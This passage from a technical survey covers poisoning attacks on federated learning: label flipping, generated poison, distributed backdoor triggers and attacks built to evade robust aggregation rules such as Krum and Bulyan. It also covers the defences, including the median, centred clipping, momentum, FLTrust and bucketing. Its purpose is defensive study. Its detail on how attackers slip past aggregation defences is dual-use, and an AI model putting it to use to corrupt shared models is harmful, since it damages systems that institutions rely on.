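A client that trains honestly can send only updates that training can produce. In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the gradient for an example with features x and label y is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of a 1. Because p − y lies between −1 and 1, one training step with learning rate η changes the parameters by at most η times the length of the longest input, whatever the labels are. Flipping one label among n examples changes the client's update by ±ηx/n, and changes the average of 100 clients by a hundredth of that. This is the federated counterpart of the limit 2K_ij, but it applies to a single step, and training takes many.

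The limit also assumes ordinary inputs. In central training, poisoned examples may have to pass a human check, so attackers often keep the labels plausible. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes that federated attackers have no such constraint because the victim cannot see their data. A malicious client can use obviously wrong labels, submit inputs far outside the normal range if its software accepts them, and replace its whole dataset between rounds.

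### How much damage flipped labels do

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, measured the effect of label flipping without manipulating updates. They divided image collections at random among 50 clients. The server selected five clients in each of 200 rounds and weighted them equally. Malicious clients relabelled all their images of a source class as a target class, then trained normally. They needed no knowledge of the network or of anyone else's data.

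The table shows the fall, in percentage points, in the source class's *recall*, which is the share of its test images that the model classifies correctly. The negative value is a slight rise in recall. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Malicious clients | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dogs labelled as cats | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
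| Fashion-MNIST, trousers labelled as dresses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, shirts labelled as T-shirts | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

The paper's abstract reports substantial drops even with a small percentage of malicious clients. This somewhat overstates the effect for these three pairs, where the source class loses about 3 points at most when 4% of clients are malicious. The description better fits coats labelled as shirts, where the loss is 7.2 points at the same percentage.

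Overall accuracy understates the damage. With 40% of clients malicious, the model recognised no dogs, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test images, so the 69.2-point fall in their recall should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Gains in other classes must have offset the other 3 points, probably gains in cats, since a model that classifies every dog as a cat is less likely to miss a cat. In tests with 10% of clients malicious, the recall of the target class rose by up to 3 points, while the other eight classes together changed by no more than 0.34 points.

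An attacker can't easily predict which pair of classes will be most vulnerable. Before any poisoning, the model mistook 200 test dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds. Yet with 40% of clients malicious, relabelling aeroplanes as birds lowered recall by 73 points, slightly more than relabelling dogs as cats did.

Malicious clients have the most effect in the last few rounds. When they stopped after round 75, the final model was nearly always as good as one trained without them. With five malicious clients among the 50, a random selection of five includes at least one of them in about 42% of rounds, and each one selected supplies a fifth of the average. Recall for dogs was 57.5% when the final round included a malicious client and 73.1% when it did not. For coats, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%. An attacker can exploit this by keeping its devices available when honest ones are not,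 for example during the day, when phones are in use and not charging. When at least a tenth of the clients were malicious, making them more available in late rounds raised the loss of recall above 20 points.

Tolpegin and colleagues also propose a way to find malicious clients. The server takes the part of each update that feeds the output for the suspected source class, reduces it to two numbers by principal component analysis, and plots the results. Malicious and honest updates formed visibly separate clusters even when only one client in 50 was malicious. However, every client in this test had data from the same distribution, so poisoning was the only systematic difference between them. The procedure also relies on a person to read the plot and decide which clients to exclude.

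### Attacks that generate their poison

Later attacks are designed to make poisoned data produce less conspicuous updates. *PCDM* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by learning to remove noise added to real ones. Each malicious client trains such a model on its own images, with two changes. First, a random *poisoning vector* disturbs the features from which the model generates an image. The vector's mean and standard deviation control how far the results depart from real images. Second, the model adds and removes noise in fewer, larger steps. A standard model may take 1,000 steps, but 48 are enough in the paper's example, where the noise level is about 0.1 per step. This saves computation on small devices, and the imperfect removal of noise leaves harmful features in the images.

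The client then trains on the generated images with unaltered software. Nobody at the server sees those images, so their realism matters only because realistic data tend to produce ordinary updates. Flipped labels, by contrast, contradict their images and push a client's updates away from those of honest clients.

Sun and colleagues tested seven attacks against eleven defences, including three robust aggregation rules, on five data sets. They report that their own attack reduced accuracy more than the others, produced fewer statistical anomalies, and evaded most of the defences. They also say that more effective attacks are usually less stealthy, because a more harmful model differs more from honest ones, so an attacker has to balance the two. All of this evidence comes from the attack's designers, and defences may adapt. An earlier method, VagueGAN, also generated plausible poisoned data,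 but defenders found that its outputs were so uniform that a client's models became suspiciously consistent.

Other attacks change both the data and the update. In the distributed backdoor attack, which is part of the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker divides a visual trigger into pieces. Each malicious client adds one piece to its own training images and enlarges its update before sending it. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor with the complete trigger, which no single client used.

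Sometimes the attacker needs no special software. *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (Wang, 2024) studied search engines that learn from users' clicks without collecting the click data. Its simulated attackers clicked on every irrelevant document they saw and never on the most relevant ones. Wang notes that model poisoning was more effective than data poisoning in earlier work, but that it requires more technical skill and computing power.

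### When poisoned data can match any update

The main result of Farhadkhani and colleagues is that data poisoning can sometimes do everything that manipulated updates can. It applies to *personalised* federated learning, in which each client n keeps its own model θ_n and the server keeps a global model ρ. Training minimises

Σ_n L_n(θ_n; D_n) + λ Σ_n ‖ρ − θ_n‖²,

where L_n is the loss of client n on its data D_n. The second term pulls the personal models and the global model together, and as λ grows without limit the system becomes ordinary federated learning with one shared model. In each round, client n sends the gradient 2λ(ρ − θ_n), and the server moves ρ in the opposite direction to the sum of the gradients.

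Suppose an attacker can steer the global model to some target by sending manipulated gradients that converge. The theorem then guarantees that there is a data set on which the attacker's client can train honestly and still bring the global model as close to the target as the attacker likes. The converse also holds.

The attacker first works out which personal model would produce the gradient it needs, then creates data from which honest training will learn that model. Suppose each model has one parameter, and ten honest clients have so much data that their personal models stay at 0. The attacker wants the global model ρ to be 1. The best value of ρ is the average of the eleven personal models, so the attacker's own must be 11. In linear regression, the attacker can label its inputs by the rule y = 11x and provide enough of them to hold its personal model at 11. With 99 honest clients it would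 need y = 100x, which is the same factor of 100 as in the earlier arithmetic, applied to the data instead of the update.

The proof assumes that the clients' losses are convex, so training cannot get stuck in a minimum that is not the lowest, and that the learning rate is constant. It also assumes that the system is *locally PAC\* learning*, meaning that a client that provides enough data generated by some set of parameters ends up with a personal model close to those parameters, whatever the other clients do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this last property for linear and logistic regression with a loss that sums the errors on a client's examples. If the loss averaged the errors instead, providing more data would not give a client more influence over its personal model.

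In linear regression, a malicious client needs only one example, but the size of its input must grow in proportion to the number of clients, and its label in proportion to the square of that number. A simple check for outliers might detect such an example. If the client uses inputs of normal size, the number of examples it needs grows with the square of the number of clients.

In classification, examples close to the boundary between classes work best, because their labels reveal most about where the boundary is. Farhadkhani and colleagues used such examples to attack a linear classifier of MNIST digits. Ten honest clients had 6,000 images each, but one attacker with 2,000 images made the global model label each digit as the next one up, and 9s as 0s. The attacker's images contained pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack restricted to that range needed far more images.

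The theorem shows only that the two kinds of attack are equally strong, and both could be weak. It also holds when the penalty is the plain distance ‖ρ − θ_n‖ instead of its square. The plain distance limits the length of each client's gradient to λ. In the digit experiment, manipulated gradients took control of the model trained with the squared penalty but not the one trained with the plain distance.

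Because poisoning data is equivalent to manipulating updates, known limits on defences against manipulated updates also apply to poisoned data. If F of N clients are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the average of the honest clients' preferred models will be less than F/(N − F) times the greatest distance between any two of those models. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, this limit is a ninth of the greatest distance. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no guarantee of this form is possible.

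### Where the equivalence stops

*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* describes the result too broadly, as a way to turn any model poisoning attack into data poisoning. The theorem concerns the model at the end of training, so it does not cover manipulated updates that keep changing or that only slow training down. It also excludes deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons, for example, changes a network's parameters without changing its predictions, so data cannot determine a unique set of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend the theory only to networks whose layers are all fixed except the last, and the attacker must then be able to produce inputs with a chosen internal representation.

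The evidence for full networks is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) start with a malicious gradient and search for images whose gradient resembles it. An exact match may not exist, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable numbers and a network typically has many more parameters. The images can therefore produce only a small part of the gradients an attacker might want.

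The attacker knows the network's current parameters, has data similar to the training set, and creates new poison at every training step. With plain averaging and 1% of contributions malicious, manipulated gradients always reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is equivalent to random guessing among ten classes. Poisoned images were less reliable at the same 1%. The most effective version made training collapse in three of four runs, while two other versions slowed training only slightly.

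The damage also depended on the training method. Under Adam, a widely used method that rescales each step, manipulated gradients still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but poisoned images did not. With 20% of contributions poisoned, the images lowered the network's best accuracy from 67.1% to between 61.2% and 62.5%, and the network took 17 to 34 passes through the data to reach its best, instead of four.

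### Is data poisoning a limited threat?

Bouaziz and colleagues attribute to Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022) the view that data poisoning does limited harm. The results of Tolpegin and colleagues fit this view when few clients are malicious, even though their server used plain averaging instead of a robust rule. The equivalence theorem is also compatible with this view, which concerns what attackers achieve with realistic numbers of clients against a defended server. The theorem establishes only that a suitable data set exists.

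Multi-Krum is a robust aggregation rule that averages only the contributions closest to one another. In experiments by Bouaziz and colleagues, poisoning 5% of the images reduced accuracy drastically, although the rule was set to tolerate 10%. Multi-Krum accepted 91% of the poisoned contributions because the attack imitated gradients only slightly different from honest ones. When two cruder attacks poisoned the same share of images, it accepted almost none of the poisoned contributions. Robust aggregation therefore protects well against some poisoned data but does not limit the harm from poisoned data in general.

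Federated learning meets some of the requirements of this stronger attack, since the server sends every selected client the current model and nobody checks whether a client's data have changed since the last round. But Bouaziz and colleagues matched one gradient at a time, whereas a federated client usually takes many training steps before it sends an update. An attacker who controls only the data would have to solve the harder problem of finding images that steer the whole sequence of steps.

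## Aggregation rules that tolerate malicious clients

The attack that let one client in a hundred choose the plain average works just as well when the clients have different weights. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove this in a few lines. Suppose that the server computes w_1Δ_1 + … + w_nΔ_n from the updates of n clients, with no weight equal to zero. For any vector U, client n can send

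Δ_n = (U − w_1Δ_1 − … − w_(n−1)Δ_(n−1)) / w_n.

The honest terms then cancel, and the sum is U. Setting w_n to zero would stop the attack, but the server would have to know which client is malicious. If the client can only estimate the honest sum, the result differs from U by the error in that estimate.

A rule that tolerates malicious clients therefore cannot be a fixed weighted sum. Most alternatives are based on values on which a majority of clients roughly agree.

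### Krum

The server could pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against one malicious client but not against two. The first sends an update so far from the others that it shifts the average of all the updates, and the second sends that average. Because the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the server always picks the second client's update.

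*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Let f be the number of malicious clients that the server wants to tolerate. Each update receives the score

s(i) = Σ_j ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖², where j runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δ_i,

and the server applies the update with the lowest score. The rule requires n > 2f + 2. It compares every pair of clients, so its cost grows with the square of their number.

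A more thorough rule would search for the n − f updates that lie closest together and average them. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculate that with 57 clients, 27 of them malicious, there are 1.4 × 10^16 possible sets of n − f updates. At a billion sets per second, one round would take more than five months.

Krum discards all but one update, which wastes most of the honest clients' work. Multi-Krum wastes less by averaging several low-scoring updates. Ignoring the f most distant updates instead of f + 1 lets either rule tolerate any number of malicious clients below n/2, as *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) explains. The guarantee becomes very weak close to that limit. For the modified Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives an error bound with the constant 6(1 +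 f/(n − 2f)), which is 6.75 for 10 malicious clients among 100 and 153 for 49.

### Median, trimmed mean and clipping

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, aggregate each parameter separately. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of the n values that the clients send for a parameter. The *trimmed mean* removes the largest fraction β and the smallest fraction β of these values, then averages the remaining (1 − 2β)n. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an estimate of the share of malicious clients, because the server must set β at least that high.

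Norm clipping keeps every client but limits the length of its update:

(1/n) Σ_i Δ_i min(1, τ/‖Δ_i‖).

An update longer than τ keeps its direction and shrinks to length τ, so f malicious clients contribute at most fτ/n to the average. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, propose *centred clipping*, which limits each update's distance from a reference point v instead, usually the result of the previous round:

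v + (1/n) Σ_i (Δ_i − v) min(1, τ/‖Δ_i − v‖).

Suppose that four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and a malicious client sends −10. The honest average is 1.0, and the rules give:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.2 |
| Median | 1.0 |
| Mean after trimming one value at each end | 0.967 |
| Krum with f = 1 | 1.0 |
| Norm clipping with τ = 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Centred clipping with v = 0.9 and τ = 0.5 | 0.88 |

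The trimmed mean is slightly too low because the server removed −10 at one end and the honest value 1.1 at the other. Sending −1,000 or 0.8 instead of −10 would have given the same result. The error depends on how widely the honest values are spread. If they had been 0, 1, 1 and 2, their average would still be 1, but the trimmed mean would have been 0.667, an error ten times as large.

### What convergence promises

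Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server and honest clients that draw their examples independently from the same distribution. Each client sends one gradient per round, and honest gradients are correct on average. Malicious clients may know everything and work together. Under these assumptions, Krum's output points on average in roughly the right direction as long as

η √d σ < ‖g‖, with η² = 2[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)].

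Here g is the true gradient, d is the number of parameters, and √d σ is the typical length of the noise in one honest gradient. With 10 malicious clients among 100, η is about 21, so the true gradient must be about 21 times as long as the noise. Larger batches reduce the noise, but if the noise from a single example is as long as g, each client needs at least 431 examples per step.

No fixed batch size is enough near a minimum, because g shrinks towards zero while the noise usually does not. The formal theorem that the gradient converges to zero assumes that the inequality holds everywhere. Blanchard and colleagues interpret the result more cautiously, as showing that training reaches a region where the gradient has norm at most η√d σ. The theorem also assumes a smooth cost function that rises steadily far from the origin and a suitable schedule of shrinking learning rates.

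Reaching a nearly flat region does not guarantee a useful model, because the region may be a saddle point, a plateau or one of a neural network's poorer minima. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit this even while Krum converges as proven. The attack works because the distance between two updates does not depend on how their difference is spread over the parameters. Two updates with a million entries are 10 apart if they differ by 0.01 in every entry, as honest updates might, but also if they differ by 10 in a single entry.

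In one experiment, 30 honest and 27 malicious clients trained a network of about 80,000 parameters on MNIST. An attack during the first 50 rounds left the model trained with Krum ineffective for at least 950 more rounds. With a lower learning rate and only nine malicious clients, Krum withstood the attack, but training became too slow to be useful.

### Bulyan and the cost of each rule

*Bulyan*, the remedy that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, combines selection by distance with a check on each parameter:

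1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time, until it has n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

An update with one extreme entry may pass the first step, but the second step excludes that entry. The paper proves that each entry of the result stays within a distance of order σ/√d of an honest client's value, where σ is now the noise of the whole gradient. The proof assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the parameters. With 30 honest and nine malicious clients, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without an attack, it learned more slowly than plain averaging when batches were very small, but the gap was slight with batches of 24 images on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

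Bulyan tolerates fewer malicious clients than Krum:

| Rule | Condition | Most malicious clients among 100 | Server's work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | none may be malicious | 0 | nd |
| Krum | n > 2f + 2 | 48 | n²(d + log n) |
| Median | f < n/2 | 49 | nd |
| Trimmed mean | f/n ≤ β < 1/2 | 49 | nd |
| Bulyan with Krum | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | n²d |
| Centred clipping | proof covers f/n ≤ 0.1 | 10 | nd |

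These limits describe when a rule can work at all, and its error may be large even with far fewer malicious clients. The limit for centred clipping comes from a proof that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to tighten, and in their experiments the rule also performed well with larger shares of malicious clients.

### More clients or more data per client

Yin and colleagues measure how far the trained model ends up from the best one. Let α be the share of malicious clients, and let each client hold s examples from the same distribution. If the loss has a single, sufficiently curved minimum, the distance is of the order of

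α/√s + 1/√(ns) for the trimmed mean, and α/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s for the median,

leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters. No algorithm can improve on the first two terms. This is a stronger promise than a small gradient, because the model ends up near the best parameters. For losses with many minima, Yin and colleagues prove only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small.

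If 10% of 100 clients are malicious and each client has 10,000 examples, the first two terms are both 0.001. Increasing the number of clients to 10,000, with 10% still malicious, lowers the second term to 0.0001 but leaves the first unchanged, so adding clients in the same proportion does not remove the attacker's influence. Giving each client more data does reduce it, because honest updates then agree more closely.

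Dependence on the number of parameters, d, seriously limits the median and the trimmed mean. The theorem for the median requires many more clients than parameters, and the error bound for the trimmed mean grows in proportion to d. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that if honest gradients satisfy only a weaker condition on their covariance, both rules can have errors √d times larger than the best possible, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. Other rules avoid this factor, but Karimireddy and colleagues point out that many of them take computing time that grows with the square of d.

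The median can still work where its theorem does not apply. Yin and colleagues trained a linear digit classifier, which has at least 7,840 parameters, on 40 machines, two of which used false labels, with 0 replaced by 9, 1 by 8 and so on. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain mean, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack was simple label poisoning and was not designed to evade either rule.

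Both proofs also restrict the shape of the noise in honest clients' updates, and Karimireddy and colleagues explain why. If an odd number of honest clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true average is 0, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. Skewed noise causes a similar error. If the values have probability density 3/x⁴ for x above 1, the mean is 1.5 but the median is about 1.26, and adding clients does not close the gap.

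The same problem appeared without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues gave 16 clients MNIST images in which each class was half as common as the one before, and each client used one image per step. Krum and the median reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem.

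### Errors that look like honest noise

No rule can always distinguish rare honest values from malicious ones. Suppose that 90 clients send 0 for a parameter and ten send 1. If the ten are malicious, the correct result is 0. If they are honest clients whose batches contained a rare kind of example, it is 0.1. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. In general, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the squared error can be of the order of αρ², where ρ is the typical distance between two honest updates. If more than half of the clients are malicious, the error has no limit.

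Small errors can add up over many rounds of training if they are always in the same direction. Suppose that the honest values for a parameter follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that ten clients among 100 always send values on the low side. The median then falls between the 40th and 41st of the 90 honest values, about 0.14σ too low. This shift is hard to notice because random noise moves the median by about 0.13σ in a typical round. Over 100 rounds, the shift adds up to 14σ, but the noise adds up to only about 1.3σ because its sign varies and it partly cancels out.

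The model drifts from the optimum until the honest gradients, which grow stronger with distance, balance the malicious shift. If the loss is shallow, this happens far from the optimum. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan. In the worst case, the excess loss stays at or above the order of ασ²/μ however long training lasts, where μ measures the curvature of the loss.

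Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, based an attack on this weakness. They expressed the size of malicious changes in standard deviations of the honest updates, and argued that Bulyan fails because the attack can defeat both of its steps. When Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 without momentum, every robust rule they tested, including centred clipping, lost substantial accuracy.

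Fang and colleagues followed in 2020 with a method for tailoring malicious updates to whichever aggregation rule the server uses. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this attack raised the error of a digit classifier trained with Krum from 10% to 90%, which is no better than guessing. The test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knew every client's data and updates. Researchers presented further attacks on current defences at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

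### Momentum makes a steady shift visible

If noise cancels over time but a malicious shift does not, the server should compare averages over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues achieve this with *momentum*, a running average that each client computes from its own gradients. In round t, client i sends

m_(t,i) = (1 − β) g_(t,i) + β m_(t−1,i),

where g_(t,i) is its new gradient and β is now a number between 0 and 1 that sets how long the average remembers earlier rounds. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages.

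With β = 0.99, each client sends roughly the average of its last 100 gradients, and the standard deviation of the noise in honest updates falls to less than a tenth of what it was. A malicious shift as large as the original noise would now be more than ten standard deviations from the honest average, so the attacker has to make the shift much smaller to hide it.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested robust aggregation rules with and without momentum on CIFAR-10, using 25 clients. Five clients were malicious in three of the attacks, and 11 were malicious in the fourth. Momentum generally improved every robust rule. Centred clipping with momentum did best in almost all cases. Against the two attacks designed to build up over time, its accuracy was very close to that of training without attackers.

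The theory also improves. With momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient approaches zero as the number of rounds T grows, at a rate of the order of

√(σ²(1/n + α)/T).

This does not contradict the limit that Yin and colleagues proved, because their limit applies to clients that reuse a fixed set of examples, while the momentum proof assumes that each client draws fresh examples in every round. Momentum averages out the noise from choosing a batch, but not the sampling error in a client's limited data.

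Training also takes longer. When 10 of 100 clients are malicious rather than none, 1/n + α rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so the same bound requires about 11 times as many rounds. The true factor may be quite different, because this comparison leaves out a constant that is as large as 4,000 in the proof for centred clipping. As the malicious share grows, the server has to use a smaller learning rate and more momentum.

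Methods that rely on clients' histories require the malicious clients to remain the same throughout training. If different clients can be malicious in each round, a client's history is uninformative, and the lower bound for methods without memory applies to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is practical for a few hospitals. Registration helps less in a network of phones, where a device may take part only once and so has no history to average.

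### A small trusted data set

All of these rules depend on a majority of clients being honest, because the server has no other evidence about the right direction. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives the server a clean data set of its own, of about 100 examples. In each round, the server trains on these examples just as a client would and obtains a reference update Δ_0. Every client then receives the trust score

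t_i = max(0, cos(Δ_i, Δ_0)),

where the cosine is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The server rescales every client's update to the length of Δ_0 and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

Σ_i t_i (‖Δ_0‖/‖Δ_i‖) Δ_i / Σ_i t_i.

Suppose that Δ_0 is (1, 0) and that two honest clients send (4, 3) and (4, −3). Both have a trust score of 0.8. If a malicious client sends (−100, 0), its score is zero and the result is (0.8, 0). If it sends (30, 40) instead, its score is 0.6 and the result is about (0.75, 0.22). The attacker can still turn the result by about 16 degrees, but it cannot gain influence by sending a longer update. Every update with a positive score has a positive component in the server's direction, so malicious clients cannot make the result point the opposite way, even if they are in the majority.

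On MNIST, the error of a network trained with FLTrust stayed at 4% under every attack that Cao and colleagues tried, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. It was also 4% when 60% of the clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust. Cao and colleagues designed FLTrust themselves, and an attack that they did not consider might be more effective.

The theorem covers any number of malicious clients, including all of them, so it cannot guarantee a better model than the server could train on its own examples. The error bound grows with the square root of d/s_0, where d is the number of parameters and s_0 is the number of trusted examples. For a million parameters and 100 trusted examples, this square root is 100. The theorem also requires a loss with a single, sufficiently curved minimum, which neural networks do not have.

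The main drawback of FLTrust is that somebody has to collect trusted data, keep it free of poison and make sure it resembles the clients' data. Cao and colleagues cite Google, which had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce such data for next-word prediction. Paying people to label 100 digits is cheap, but 100 examples may represent a varied population badly. If the sample does not represent an honest client's data, that client's update may be at an angle of more than 90 degrees to the server's, and FLTrust then gives it a weight of zero.

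## When honest clients hold different data

*Heterogeneity* means that honest clients' data follow different distributions (the data are "non-IID"). For instance, hospitals treat different populations, and phone owners write about different things. Robust aggregation rules depend on most clients sending roughly similar updates, but honest clients with different data may not do so.

Suppose five honest clients send −1, −1, −1, −1 and 9 for one parameter. The mean is 1, but the median is −1. Krum, set to tolerate one malicious client, also returns −1, as does the trimmed mean with one value removed at each end. All three rules move the parameter in the wrong direction.

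Larger batches and momentum do not reduce this split, because the fifth client's data differ from the others' in every round. They would help if the clients had similar data, since the split would then come from noise in small batches. Suppose that each client's loss is ½(θ − a)², where a is −1 for four clients and 9 for the fifth. Training with the mean ends at θ = 1, where the four clients each have a loss of 2 and the fifth has a loss of 32. Training with the median ends at θ = −1, where the four have no loss and the fifth has a loss of 50. The average loss rises from 8 to 10, entirely because of the fifth client.

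### Rare classes and copied updates

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who proposed centred clipping, measured this failure in a second paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020). They again used MNIST images in which each class was rarer than the one before, this time with 20 clients and no attacker. They also used balanced data to test an attack called *mimic*, in which five of 25 clients were malicious and all copied one honest client's updates. The table gives the accuracy of each rule when clients had similar data and when they had different data. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

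| Rule | No attacker, similar data | No attacker, different data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The median reached 80% accuracy even though it learned few of the digits. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the failing rules learned only the two or three most common ones. Similarly, a model trained by a federation of hospitals could fail to learn a disease that only one hospital sees regularly. That hospital would supply updates in every round and get back a model that is no use for patients with the disease.

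Mimic exploits the same weakness. The copied updates are genuine, so inspecting their content cannot reveal them as malicious, but they make one client's data look six times as common as it is. Centred clipping did much better than the other robust rules, probably because it shortens unusual updates instead of discarding them. However, the right clipping length depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server does not know.

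### An unusual client or a malicious one

As with rare values in noisy batches, the server cannot determine whether the client that sends 9 is honest or malicious. The correct result is 1 if the client is honest and −1 if it is malicious, so any answer is wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases.

More generally, if a share δ of the clients send a value that differs by a from everyone else's, the error is at least δa/2 in one of the two cases. Let ζ² be the average squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their mean. If the unusual clients are honest, ζ² = δ(1 − δ)a², and therefore

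squared error ≥ δζ² / (4(1 − δ)).

In the example, δ is 1/5 and ζ² is 16, which gives 1 again. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, δζ², on the squared gradient of the final model. The bound holds for every algorithm, however long training lasts.

This argument assumes that the server has no evidence except the updates. A trusted data set, as in FLTrust, provides more evidence, but it helps only if the trusted examples also represent the unusual clients.

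The argument also assumes that honest clients disagree even at the best parameters. A large enough network may fit every client's data at once, and then all the honest gradients shrink to zero together and a malicious update stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues formalise this by requiring the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean to be at most B² times the squared length of that mean. If B² is less than 1/(60cδ), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule, the error approaches zero. They consider this condition realistic for modern networks, but it is strict, since B² must be below 1/6 when 10% of clients are malicious (δ = 0.1) and c = 1. The condition fails if two hospitals give the same image different diagnoses, because no model can fit both.

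Finally, the argument assumes that malicious clients can send anything an unusual honest client might send. Clients that can falsify only their labels have less freedom, which favours the plain mean.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

Even where some error is unavoidable, many rules make a larger one than necessary. *Bucketing*, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, works in three steps:

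1. The server shuffles the updates.
2. It divides them into groups of s and averages each group.
3. It applies a robust rule to the averages.

Suppose 51 honest clients send +1 and 50 send −1. The mean is about 0.01, but the median is 1. If the server first averages random pairs, about half of the pairs combine a +1 with a −1 and average 0, so the median of the pair averages is almost certainly 0.

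Averaging clients' values in groups of s divides the variance by s, but one malicious client can spoil its whole group, so the malicious share can grow by a factor of up to s. The groups have to be larger when few clients are unusual. Suppose 20 of 100 honest clients send 9 and the rest send −1, so the true mean is 1. About 64% of pairs contain no 9, so the median of the pair averages is usually −1. Groups of four usually give a median of 1.5, which is much closer to the mean, but if 5% of clients were malicious, they could then spoil 20% of the groups.

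Without an attacker, bucketing in pairs raised accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% for the median and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median. Under the mimic attack, it raised accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median, but only from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum. The plain mean reached 92.7% under this attack, still slightly better than any robust rule with or without bucketing.

*Fixing by Mixing* objects that the guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random shuffles. An unlucky shuffle may group similar clients together, leaving the averages as far apart as the original updates while malicious clients still spoil extra groups. Its alternative, *nearest-neighbour mixing*, is deterministic. To tolerate f malicious clients among n, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself, and then applies a robust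 rule.

In the example with 101 clients and f = 10, each update is replaced by an average of 91 updates. For a client that sent +1, the average includes all 51 updates of +1 and 40 of −1, which gives 0.12. For a client that sent −1, the average is −0.10. The median is now 0.12 instead of 1.

To compare rules, *Fixing by Mixing* defines a coefficient κ, such that the squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 for 10 malicious clients among 100. Leaving out numerical constants, κ is about 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for the median. Mixing lowers κ to the order of f/n for all of them. For training with full gradients, the squared gradient of the final model is then at most

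4κζ² + 4L(F_0 − F*)/T,

where T is the number of rounds, L limits how fast the gradient can change, and F_0 and F* are the initial loss and the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears as training goes on, and the first matches the lower bound up to a constant.

Mixing helps little when only one honest client has unusual data. If five clients send the values −1, −1, −1, −1 and 9, and f = 1, mixing changes the 9 to 1.5 and leaves the others at −1, so the median is still −1. Because the server must be able to ignore any one of the five clients, it will sometimes ignore an honest one.

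### Why the plain mean can win against false labels

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, assume a weaker attacker. Malicious clients may falsify any share of their labels, but their inputs are genuine and they carry out the training correctly. The paper measures two distances from the average honest gradient:

- ξ is the greatest distance of any honest client's gradient, so it measures heterogeneity.
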